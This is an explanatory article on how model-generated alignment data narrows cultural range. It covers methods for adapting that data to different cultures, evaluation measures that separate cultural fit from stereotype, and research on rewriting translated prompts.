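# Methods for adapting model-generated alignment data to different cultures

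## How models write alignment data and where cultural range is lost

A large language model learns in two phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but answers questions unreliably. Developers then train it on alignment data, which consists of examples, comparisons and scores that teach a model how to behave. People wrote and graded much of this data for the early chat models. Language models now do a large share of the writing and grading because they are faster and far cheaper.

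Much of the generated data starts in English and reflects life in a handful of societies, yet it shapes models that answer users everywhere. Researchers have proposed corrections at almost every stage, from rewriting prompts to paying annotators in each region. They aim for cultural fit, meaning agreement with what members of a culture know, value and do, including where those members disagree. These corrections can easily produce a model that swaps in local names and dishes but otherwise gives the same advice.

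### From prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes, "My mother died last year, and my father is 78 and not coping alone. Should I move him into a care home?" A question like this becomes training material in a few steps. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's recipe for turning a base model into a chat model, is one of the clearest public accounts of those steps.

The Tulu team first took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and from older public datasets, and had a model write others. A teacher model, which writes or rewrites training data for another model, then answers each prompt. The team sampled four models for each prompt, which in our example would give four answers about the father. A model judge (a general language model instructed to score or compare responses) then rated each answer from 1 to 5. The team used these ratings to build preference pairs, each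 consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The largest mix held more than 330,000 pairs.

The team tried five model judges before choosing GPT-4o, largely for convenience and price. The choice of judge made little difference to the resulting models' average scores, which lay between 56.6 and 57.3. But the tests covered knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction-following and safety. None of them measured whether advice about a father suits anyone in Lagos or Jakarta, so two judges that favour quite different family arrangements could have produced models with the same score.

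Filters at several points remove items that are in the wrong language or of poor quality. In one trial, programs checked whether the responses in more than 66,000 instruction-following examples met their stated constraints, and about 26,000 examples passed. Programs that check constraints such as word limits cannot check whether advice makes sense in a household of three generations.

Some newer pipelines don't judge each answer individually. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses "delta learning", the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs are based on GPT-4.1's choices among 23 open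 models, and 10,000 cover longer conversations. In the first group, Qwen3-32B's answer about the father is preferred whatever it recommends.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) compares the three usual training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one target response for each prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to score responses as a chosen group of people would, then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

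The penalty deserves a closer look, because it governs how much variety survives. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where the first term is the base model's probability, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Say the base model is equally likely to suggest touring care homes and to suggest that the family take the father in, and the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model suggests care homes 55% of the time. At 10 it does so 88% of the time, and at 50 practically always. A slight lean among the raters has become the only answer, and nobody ever decided that the other one was wrong.

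### What the answer takes for granted

A teacher model trained mostly on English text would probably produce a checklist: assess what help the father needs, ask what he wants, compare fees, visit several homes, and avoid deciding out of guilt. This is sensible advice in much of the United States or Britain, but it assumes that the father's own preference comes first, that the user decides (and not an eldest brother, or all the siblings together), that care is a service paid for by savings, insurance or the state, and that there is a decent home nearby. It treats duty only as guilt to be managed, though many users would call duty the main consideration.

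Writing a "Chinese answer" or a "German answer" instead is difficult because people within one culture can disagree. The World Values Survey (2023), a repeated international survey that researchers often use as the human reference for models, includes an example. One of its statements, as *Family policy from a global perspective* quotes it, is that adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Almost everyone interviewed in China agreed, while German respondents were divided and Dutch respondents clearly leaned towards disagreeing (World Values Survey, 2024). A minority in Taiwan disagreed, but very few people in mainland China did. The shares below are calculated from raw counts, without weighting to match each population.

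| Place and year | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Germany, 2017–18 | 48% | 15% | 36% |
| Netherlands, 2022 | 12% | 28% | 54% |

English speakers don't agree on an answer either. In response to the item *Adult children should care for parents* in Understanding Society, a British household survey, about 39% agreed, 22% disagreed and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. So the checklist reflects a narrow range of views even within the society it comes from.

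The Chinese figure doesn't settle what to tell the user either. Someone can fully accept the duty and think that paying for a good home fulfils it. *Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction* (2022) describes this kind of tension in Singapore, based on people's responses to fictional stories about care robots. Participants held to the ideal of the devoted child even where a robot would have made care easier, and some worried about how using one would look to others. The paper also describes a pragmatic habit of counting costs, long encouraged by the state, alongside the Confucian values. A model with one Singaporean answer would leave out one side of this tension. This kind of loss is called cultural flattening, in which differences between or within cultures disappear as a model settles on a few answers.

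### Why translation keeps the assumptions

The cheapest way to get alignment data in Indonesian is to translate the English example. The translator, usually a model, finds a word for "care home" and smooths the grammar, but the prompt still comes from a person who expects to make the decision alone and has care homes to choose from. The response still opens with the father's autonomy and then discusses fees. If the example is a preference pair, the translation keeps the original label, so the checklist is still marked as the better answer even though no Indonesian compared the two.

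Translating only the prompt and having a teacher model write a new answer in Indonesian fixes some of the stilted phrasing, but the question keeps its original framing, which influences the answer. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) argue that, in multilingual training data generally, even a high-quality translation keeps the meaning of the English prompt and rarely adapts its content, so developers train models in many languages on the needs and assumptions of English speakers. They rewrote the translated prompts before generating responses, which improved the resulting models.

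### Evidence that post-training narrows the range

In an early study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared the answers of nine open models at different stages of training to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. On their similarity measure, the base version of Llama 2 was only 0.3 percentage points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, but the chat version was 4.5 points closer. The gap between the United States and China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base version was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Germany and Australia showed no significant change relative to the United States.

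Those shifts are modest, and the models are old. Ryan and colleagues also found that post-training improved reading comprehension in most of the languages they tested, so a model can evidently get better at reading a language such as Swahili while its opinions move toward those of Americans. One model, Tulu 2, improved in all nine languages. They attribute this to its fine-tuning data, 13% of which was in languages other than English, mostly by accident.

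Cultural fit requires more than similarity to a country's typical answers, because a model can match the typical respondent and still miss the variation among people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured this variation. The study turned World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries into personas, which are descriptions of people (age, place, beliefs and so on) for a model to imitate. Models then answered six survey questions in character, for a total of 10,000 respondent–question pairs. Dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers gives a ratio, where 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the real ones.

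For the Llama 3.1 70B base model, the ratio was 1.22, so its answers were somewhat too scattered. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the Tulu 3 recipe, lowered the ratio to 0.59, while the share of exactly correct answers rose by less than one point. The ratio was 0.64 after the next stage, DPO, and 0.60 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The base model showed no difference between five Western countries and the other seven, but after fine-tuning the ratio was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

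The size of that first drop is less certain. The base model received the persona as plain text to continue, while the later versions received it as a chat message, and this difference in format may account for some of the drop. The format would not obviously explain why Nigerians and Indonesians lost more than Germans. However, all the prompts were in English. The Qwen 3.5 9B model also showed almost no gap between the two groups of countries, so the unevenness depends on the model as well as the procedure.

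Some loss of variation is also welcome. One of the six questions is whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale where 1 means never. GPT-4o answered 1 for every persona, while the average among Kenyan respondents was 3.44. Few developers would want a chatbot's own advice to reproduce that variation, though a researcher using the model to predict Kenyan opinion would need it to. The care-home question is different because the competing answers are all reasonable.

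Dierking and colleagues ran an experiment that the comparisons above lack, using questions of the second sort, everyday decisions with two defensible answers. They trained copies of three models toward one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested them throughout training. With supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the models' answers favoured the trained side early in the first pass through the data. The same happened on questions about family life, which the researchers had excluded from training. A model that had learned to favour individual choice in other areas would probably favour it for the father as well.

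More troubling, the models grew steadily worse at giving the other side even when explicitly asked for it. In most failures, they could no longer pick out which of two responses expressed the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the ability. The setup was deliberately one-sided, while commercial training mixes many aims, so the numbers do not transfer to deployed chatbots. Still, the finding matters for cultural prompting, which means telling a model which country or culture to write for or answer from, because it relies on an ability that alignment training can weaken.

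Instruction tuning shifts models in more varied directions than claims of Americanization suggest. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on cases where custom and personal preference conflict. Tuning shifted Llama the most toward allowing the personal preference and Qwen slightly in the same direction, but it shifted DeepSeek and Mistral toward following the cultural norm.

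Mixing several teacher models may not recover much range, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases within a single model and ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. Model judges and reward models also tracked human ratings less well on responses where people's preferences diverged, which is a problem for questions like the father's.

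*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures prove less than they seem to. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, and even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Nobody had measured how similar a set of human answers would be. Some excess similarity remained, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, and in a new test of 15 newer models, 80% of metaphors about time involved a river. But rewording the prompt reliably increased variety. The questions were in English and the measure was general similarity, so neither paper shows how much cultural range a second teacher would add. Based on both papers, I think it would add less than its different brand name suggests.

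### Where a developer can intervene

Each step that the father's question passed through is a place to change something.

1. The prompt can describe a situation that a local user would recognise, with the siblings, the spare room and the cost of a live-in helper already in it.
2. For the response, the developer can use cultural prompting or give the teacher a persona, say a daughter in Surabaya who works shifts.
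3. Source material such as survey results, local articles or pension rules gives the teacher something to draw on besides what it absorbed in pretraining.
4. People in the region can supply the human judgement. If they split 60 to 40 on the care home, the data can keep the split.
5. The reward can come from a reward model fitted to those people's choices, or from a model judge with local criteria, so that the answer about taking the father in does not start 0.2 behind.
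6. Principles can come from a constitution, a written set of principles that a model uses to revise or grade responses. A local one might spell out what children owe their parents, which raises the question of who gets to write it.
7. Selection decides what the new model ever sees. Explicitly cultural content thins out sharply after pretraining, as Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, found, and a filter can keep more of it.

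## How to tell cultural fit from stereotype

Suppose that after one of these changes, the model gives different advice about the ageing father to a user in Surabaya and a user in Rotterdam. That difference alone is little evidence of cultural fit. The model might mention *rendang* and Friday prayers to the Indonesian user, then recommend comparing care homes by price. Or it might tell every Indonesian user that a good child takes the father in, however small the flat. Both answers show stereotyped variation, meaning differences between outputs for different cultures that rest on surface markers or on an assumed typical member of the culture. Neither has cultural fit, because neither deals with what the user has to weigh up.

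### Four things a test can measure

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into four categories, based on what their designers assumed culture is. The table applies these categories to elder care.

| What the test measures | Example | How a model can pass without cultural fit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | At what age can an Indonesian civil servant draw a pension? | It recalls the rule but never uses it in advice |
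| Stated values | Do adult children have a duty to provide long-term care? | It gives the country's most common answer for everyone |
| Conduct in social situations | A user hints that her eldest brother expects to decide. What should she do? | It defers to the brother because she is Indonesian, and ignores the hint |
| Bias | Does the model assume that a daughter will do the caring? | It gives everybody the same bland answer |

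Most prominent benchmarks cover the first two rows, which are the easiest to score, but success in one row is weak evidence of success in the others. *CCBENCH* (2026) tested models on health conversations in which users only hinted at their norms. The models were fairly good at noticing when a user did not follow a traditional norm, but poor at using non-Western values that a user had signalled. Their default answers contained too little cultural content to include many stereotypes, so the models would have done well on a bias test alone.

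The link between stated values and conduct is also weak in people. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in a questionnaire about their general values and then ranked the values that mattered in specific situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated the situational values into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would push the figure towards 50%, so the true link may be stronger.

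Still, priorities clearly changed with the topic. Averaged across the four cultures, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice, while self-direction had three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices. The generalization "Koreans value conformity" is therefore not enough for a model to advise a Korean who wants to change careers.

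### What the usual tests capture and miss

Multiple-choice benchmarks are cheap and easy to score, and they show when a model lacks basic cultural knowledge. Their weakness is how designers build the answer options. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared test of everyday knowledge across cultures, each question has four options reflecting different countries or regions. The correct option is the answer that got the most votes in the target region. Annotators also flagged questions with more than one correct answer for removal. This gives the test clearer answers, but it discards cases where people in a region do things in several ways.

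A model may also find the right option without knowledge of the culture. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes how models can beat chance when given only the options, for instance by picking the odd one out. If three options belong to other countries, recognising those countries may be enough to find the answer.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking the same questions in two formats. The 296 questions came from Igbo community sources in Nigeria and covered matters such as kinship, burial and proverbs. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% with English multiple-choice prompts. For a sample of 59 questions, the researchers removed the options and asked eight models to explain the answer in two to four sentences. Native evaluators found the explanations seriously lacking in both accuracy and cultural detail.

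The ratings also showed that switching from English to Igbo mainly damaged the language of the open-ended answers and its suitability for the situation. Most models' cultural knowledge was already poor in English and did not get significantly worse in Igbo. Llama's multiple-choice score fell to 46.1% when the prompts switched to Igbo, which on its own looks like a loss of cultural knowledge.

Native ratings are the best of the common tests for judging an actual piece of advice. Replacing the raters with a model judge loses much of the benefit, since the automated judges' scores in the Igbo study matched people's scores on language quality but not on cultural accuracy.

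A few human raters cannot represent a whole population, and their overall preferences may have little to do with culture. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons users gave for preferring one response over another in PRISM, an existing dataset of rated conversations. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

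Raters also need to know whose opinion to give. Yao and colleagues asked participants what they personally valued and, separately, what they thought their community expected, and the answers differed. When language models simulated members of these cultures, their answers were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values. This is a useful sign of stereotyping, because the models reproduced a culture's reputation among its members better than the members' own values.

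Survey matching, the comparison with real respondents that Ryan and Ziaei both used, covers far more people. It captures stated values and, with enough data, disagreement about them, but it doesn't capture people's behavior or their reasons. Yao and colleagues describe a Singaporean and a Chinese participant who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. Their answers would look identical on a survey, although the first cared about accuracy and the second about social harm and public order.

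### Measuring agreement and difference

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, define two measures that are useful for judging survey-based methods. Let $M(q,p,c)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ when it imitates persona $p$ from culture $c$, and $H(q,p,c)$ the answer of the matching human respondent. $S$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. Agreement with human respondents is

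$$A=\mathbb{E}_{q,c,p}\left[S\big(M(q,p,c),\,H(q,p,c)\big)\right]$$

and the difference between answers given for different cultures is

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{q,\,c_i\neq c_j}\left[1-S\big(M(q,p_i,c_i),\,M(q,p_j,c_j)\big)\right]$$

For $S$, Zhang and colleagues use soft accuracy, which gives partial credit on ordered scales. For two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ to a question with $k$ options,

$$S(y_i,y_j)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{|y_i-y_j|}{k-1} & \text{if the options have an order}\\[2mm] 1 \text{ if } y_i=y_j,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

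On a five-point scale, answering 4 when the respondent said 5 scores 0.75, and answering 1 scores nothing.

A model that stereotypes a population can agree with individual respondents more often than one that reflects the population's range of answers. Suppose 60% of a population answers yes to some question. A model that always answers yes will match a randomly chosen respondent 60% of the time. A model that answers yes 60% of the time reproduces the population's distribution exactly, but it matches a random respondent only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It could match more often only if the personas indicated which people answer yes, and details such as age and education usually don't.

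Partial credit can also reward a model for always choosing the middle option. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that does this is an average of 1.2 points away from a respondent, for a soft accuracy of 0.70. A model that reproduces the even spread is 1.6 points away and scores only 0.60, even though four out of five people chose something other than the middle option. Zhang and colleagues saw models drift towards both majority answers and middle options after fine-tuning on survey data.

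The difference measure helps expose this. Real respondents from the 14 countries in their study had a difference of 37.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a model that scores far below that is making cultures too similar. But a high value does not guarantee quality. On the World Values Survey statement about children's duty of care, scored on a three-point scale and excluding people who gave no answer, a model that makes every Chinese persona agree and every Dutch persona disagree gets a difference of 1.00. Real Chinese and Dutch respondents, paired at random, differ by only about 0.7.

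The stereotype also scores higher on agreement with real Dutch respondents, at 0.72, than a model that reproduced the actual Dutch split, which would score 0.64. Anyone choosing by the highest score would therefore pick the stereotype on both measures.

Two randomly chosen Dutch respondents differ by about 0.36 on this item, so the figure for different cultures includes ordinary disagreement between individuals. Researchers also need to calculate the same quantity within each culture, or use a ratio of standard deviations like the one in Ziaei's study.

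Another option is to compare whole distributions of answers with a measure such as the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, and is zero only when the model reproduces the human distribution. But it needs many model answers to each question. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) used it with one answer for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. With a single answer, the distance is the average gap between that answer and the respondents' answers, so a safe middle option gets the same advantage as before.

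The study usefully distinguishes between how far a prompt moves a model's answers and whether it moves them closer to people's. Asking Qwen3-235B questions in the local language shifted its answers by 0.128 on a scale of 0 to 1, but left them 0.034 further from the matching respondents' answers.

A model can match the distribution of human answers to every question and still combine those answers unrealistically. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared how strongly answers to different questions correlate in models and in people. With its best settings, a small Mistral model came about as close to average American answers as some Western countries come to each other. Yet its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were tied together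 too rigidly, somewhat like those of a caricatured conservative who holds every conservative opinion.

### How much survey results depend on the test

All these measures assume that a model's answers reflect lasting properties of the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) split this assumption into three parts and tested each with five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Stability* means that a model's apparent culture stays the same when only the format of a question changes. *Extrapolation* means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability* means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would.

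The stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey items, with answers from 15 countries. The prompts were varied by reversing the order of the options or requesting an option's text instead of its number. The standard deviation between countries' answers was 0.114 on a scale of 0 to 1, and these trivial changes often shifted model answers by more than that.

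Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models might reveal indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite poles of six cultural dimensions from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models then rated 100 pairs of letters for each dimension. The researchers varied whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, whether the models gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether the prompt described a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach.

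Asking for reasons had an effect size of 0.770 on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on preferences about power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy). Some apparent preferences are evidently much more fragile than others.

To test extrapolation, the researchers divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered Hofstede's questionnaire for its share. They grouped the countries by similarity on all six dimensions, then repeated the grouping with fewer. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the original groups little better than chance, and agreement passed 0.8 (where 1 is a perfect match) only with substantially more dimensions. Real national scores gave much the same result, so the problem is partly the assumption that a few dimensions can sum up a culture. The design is also weak because only one model answered for each country,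 so differences between models could look like differences between countries.

In the steerability test, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, the distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of different countries. An automatically optimised prompt, which included example answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, by this measure, a country's answers were closer on average to those of other countries than to those of a model imitating its people.

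That comparison is probably too harsh. GlobalOpinionQA records the share of each country's respondents who chose each option, and national averages are much smoother than any single set of answers. A real Jordanian's answers might well be further from the Jordanian average than the Lebanese average is. The large improvement from a better prompt also suggests that the first ratio reflects the prompt's wording as much as the models' abilities.

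In their final experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study had forced the model to choose between pairs of outcomes. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared. GPT-4o may give the neutral answer simply because of its training, and a slight preference still matters wherever a model has to choose. But readers would get a very different impression depending on which version a paper reported.

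Khan and colleagues do not reject survey-based tests altogether. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and invite others to try to overturn the result.

Nguyen and Ahmad later measured the noise directly in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). They gave 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated samples to the variation between 30 wordings of the prompt, and compared this total noise with the spread between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

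That ratio divides by the disagreement among models, not among cultures, so similar models would look noisy even if each were fairly consistent. Refusals are a separate problem, because Llama 3.1 8B would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that best separate countries.

However, the broad finding of earlier research held up. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in its "self-expression" half, which is consistent with a lean towards Western, English-speaking positions. Surveys can support a general claim like this much better than a claim that a new method has moved a model two points closer to Indonesia. To support the second claim, developers would have to show that rewording the prompt does not produce a similar gain.

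Newer models still need that check. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.007 closer to people's answers when the prompt mentioned the user's country, but 0.073 closer when it asked the model to predict what someone from that country would say.

### The case against culture benchmarks and the case for surveys

Anthropological critics object to the benchmarks' idea of culture, so better statistics would not satisfy them. AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six common flaws: designers draw on websites dominated by Western, urban users, treat countries as cultures, use a few annotators to represent a whole group, reduce moral judgement to rating scales, treat majority opinion as the truth, and leave out the context of questions. One benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Uzor and colleagues found a question in another about the main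 Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

The sample was small and hand-picked, so it cannot show how common each flaw is across the field. But the objection to majority answers applies to the father's case. If three in five people would take him in, the answer key marks the other two as wrong about their own culture.

Many projects collect cultural facts from online discussions, in the form "in this group, people believe that". In their argument about stereotypes in *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman point out that these discussions record what has become noticeable enough to talk about. For example, Americans in the Midwest say "pop" for a fizzy drink, and people elsewhere know this about them. That outside awareness is itself part of culture, and it can persist after the habit itself has faded. People still describe "authentic"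 Pittsburghers in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

A model trained on such text would learn that Indonesian families look after their elders, but it might never learn how siblings divide the cost of a live-in helper, because people who all know this have little reason to explain it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can learn only stereotypes from projects of this kind. That seems too strong for checkable facts such as pension rules, but it is a fair warning about generalisations.

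One suggestion is to aim for localization, which means adapting a particular product to a particular audience. For a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality.

The best argument for surveys is that no other source offers comparable evidence on the same scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which has 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, citing its nationally representative sampling and standard answer format. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) reports that the survey and its European counterpart together cover 92 countries, but also notes doubts about whether answers are fully comparable between countries. For Europe, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey, partly because earlier research found that its short values questionnaire works more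 consistently across nations.

Some of the critics' complaints are also more about how researchers summarise surveys than about the surveys themselves. The World Values Survey keeps a record for each respondent, so researchers can compare young and old, or city and countryside, instead of reducing a country to one answer. These comparisons matter because the average difference in values between demographic groups within a culture is close to the difference between cultures (0.306 and 0.354, according to Yao and colleagues). Thirty interviews could show why some Dutch people feel a duty to care for their parents, but could not reliably establish whether 12% or 25% of the population feels that way. However, surveys cannot show whether a particular answer would help the man in Surabaya whose father is not coping.

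### Checks to apply to each method

1. **Held-out topics.** If the training data covered work and religion, test the model on family care. Improvement only on familiar topics may mean that the model has memorised typical answers.
2. **Spread within a culture.** Compare the variation among personas from one country with the variation among real respondents there, and report it beside agreement and difference. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples per question for stable estimates.
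3. **Native ratings.** Have people from the culture judge open-ended answers, scoring cultural accuracy separately from fluency. Tell them whether to give their own view or their community's.
4. **Swapped substance.** Keep the country's name, the food and the greeting, but replace the advice with advice suited to another culture. Raters, model judges and reward models should all lower their scores. If the scores stay the same, they were rewarding the labels.

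## Rewriting translated prompts for local life

A translated question keeps the assumptions of its English original, so one remedy is to have a model rewrite each translation for speakers of the new language before any model answers it. Developers can still draw on their cheap supply of English prompts.

### How prompt rewriting works

Mora and colleagues started from about 280,000 English prompts that users had written to chatbots. They drew 10,000 for each of 12 languages: German, Spanish, Czech, Ukrainian, Greek, Hungarian, Slovak, Croatian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Basque and Welsh. A specialised model translated the prompts, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, then rewrote them in two passes.

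The first pass only made the prompts' wording sound natural. In the second, the researchers told Gemma to act as a "cultural adapter" for the language and change whatever would feel out of place to a typical speaker. Gemma could replace idioms, holidays, pop-culture references and incidental place names with local equivalents, but it had to preserve the prompt's meaning and intent and could not invent new cultural references. In another version of the data, the second pass made each prompt harder instead.

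Gemma then answered every prompt without instructions about culture. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Command R7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on the different versions of the data, mixed with standard training examples. A copy trained on plain translations served as the baseline.

Let $P_{\text{English}}$ be the distribution of English prompts and $T$ a rewriting pass. For any one language, a translated prompt $t$ becomes the rewritten prompt $x$:

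$$x = T_{\text{cultural}}\big(T_{\text{natural}}(t)\big), \qquad t \sim \text{translate}(P_{\text{English}})$$

The training examples, each pairing a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, then follow the distribution

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)=P_{\text{rewritten}}(x)\,P_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)$$

The first factor is the distribution of rewritten prompts, and the second is the teacher's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. Rewriting changes only the first factor, but this can change the answers a great deal. Suppose the teacher produces the care-home checklist 90% of the time for prompts about care homes and 30% for prompts about how siblings should share a parent's care. If rewriting turns half of the first kind of prompt into the second, the checklist's share of the training answers falls from 90% to 60%.

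In a toy German example, the passes rewrite a question about Thanksgiving food. The naturalness pass replaces "Thanksgiving" with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, and the answer changes from American dishes to bread, fruit, pumpkin and potatoes. But Germans mark *Erntedankfest* mainly in church, so the question is still about a big dinner on a day when few families hold one. The cultural pass adds "in Germany" and moves the meal to Christmas, when German families do gather to eat.

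In the real data, a rewrite could change the question. One English user had asked whether people in the UK can hold a part-time job alongside a permanent one. The Spanish cultural rewrite kept the UK, as instructed, but changed the permanent job to a full-time one. Most cultural rewrites also made only small changes. The edit distance between prompts and their translations (the number of character changes relative to the text's length) was 0.24 after the naturalness pass and 0.30 after the cultural one.

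### What improved

The table gives average scores across languages. Global-MMLU consists of academic questions translated from English, Include44 takes its questions from local academic and professional exams, and MGSM contains math word problems. The last two columns show how often GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred a model's answers to the baseline's on difficult requests (mArenaHard) and creative writing (PolyWrite).

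| Training prompts | Global-MMLU | Include44 | MGSM | mArenaHard wins | PolyWrite wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 | – | – |
| Made natural | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Rewritten culturally | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Made harder | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half cultural, half harder | 57.2 | 51.8 | 67.3 | 67.7% | 66.9% |

These are large gains from changing at most 10,000 prompts per language. Better phrasing had almost no effect on scores in the three exam-style tests, which supports Mora and colleagues' argument that good translation is not enough.

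They also had people compare answers to 80 creative-writing prompts in German and Spanish. The annotators preferred the model trained on the half-and-half mix to the baseline. When they gave reasons, they most often faulted the baseline's grammar (23 times) and fluency (19). The list of reasons did not include local relevance, so the ratings show that the mix produced better German and Spanish prose but are little evidence of whether its content suited German or Spanish readers.

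### How much of the gain is cultural

The best evidence for a cultural effect comes from a subset of Global-MMLU in which annotators had labeled whether each question depends on cultural knowledge. Cultural rewriting raised accuracy from 60.5% to 67.0% on the culture-sensitive questions, but only from 67.7% to 70.0% on the others. However, making prompts harder instead raised accuracy on the culture-sensitive questions nearly as much, to 66.6%.

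The local exam results support the same conclusion. Harder prompts helped slightly more than cultural ones, both overall and on the questions about culture, where the scores were 58.1% with harder prompts, 56.8% with cultural prompts and 52.4% for the baseline. Cultural rewriting also improved mathematics by 9.8 points, more than the 3.8 points it added on the local exams. Cultural knowledge does not help with mathematics, so the rewriting must have improved something else as well.

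The model also improved in English, even though no English prompts were rewritten. With cultural rewriting in the other languages, its English score rose from 60.5 to 66.5 on Global-MMLU and from 74.5 to 84.0 on MGSM. Judged by GPT-4.1, the model's English answers won 84.6% of comparisons on mArenaHard, the highest rate of the 13 languages tested, but in creative writing English had the lowest win rate, at 59.4%. Cultural adaptation probably doesn't explain the English gains, because the prompts were adapted to life in places such as Greece and Latvia, not English-speaking countries.

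Making prompts harder can also add local content. When Gemma made the question about two jobs harder, it invented a Spanish citizen who works remotely for a Spanish company and is considering part-time work in Britain, and it asked about tax and social security in both countries. This gave the teacher a prompt more specific to Spain than the cultural rewrite did. Both methods may therefore have added local content, so their similar scores do not prove that such content is useless.

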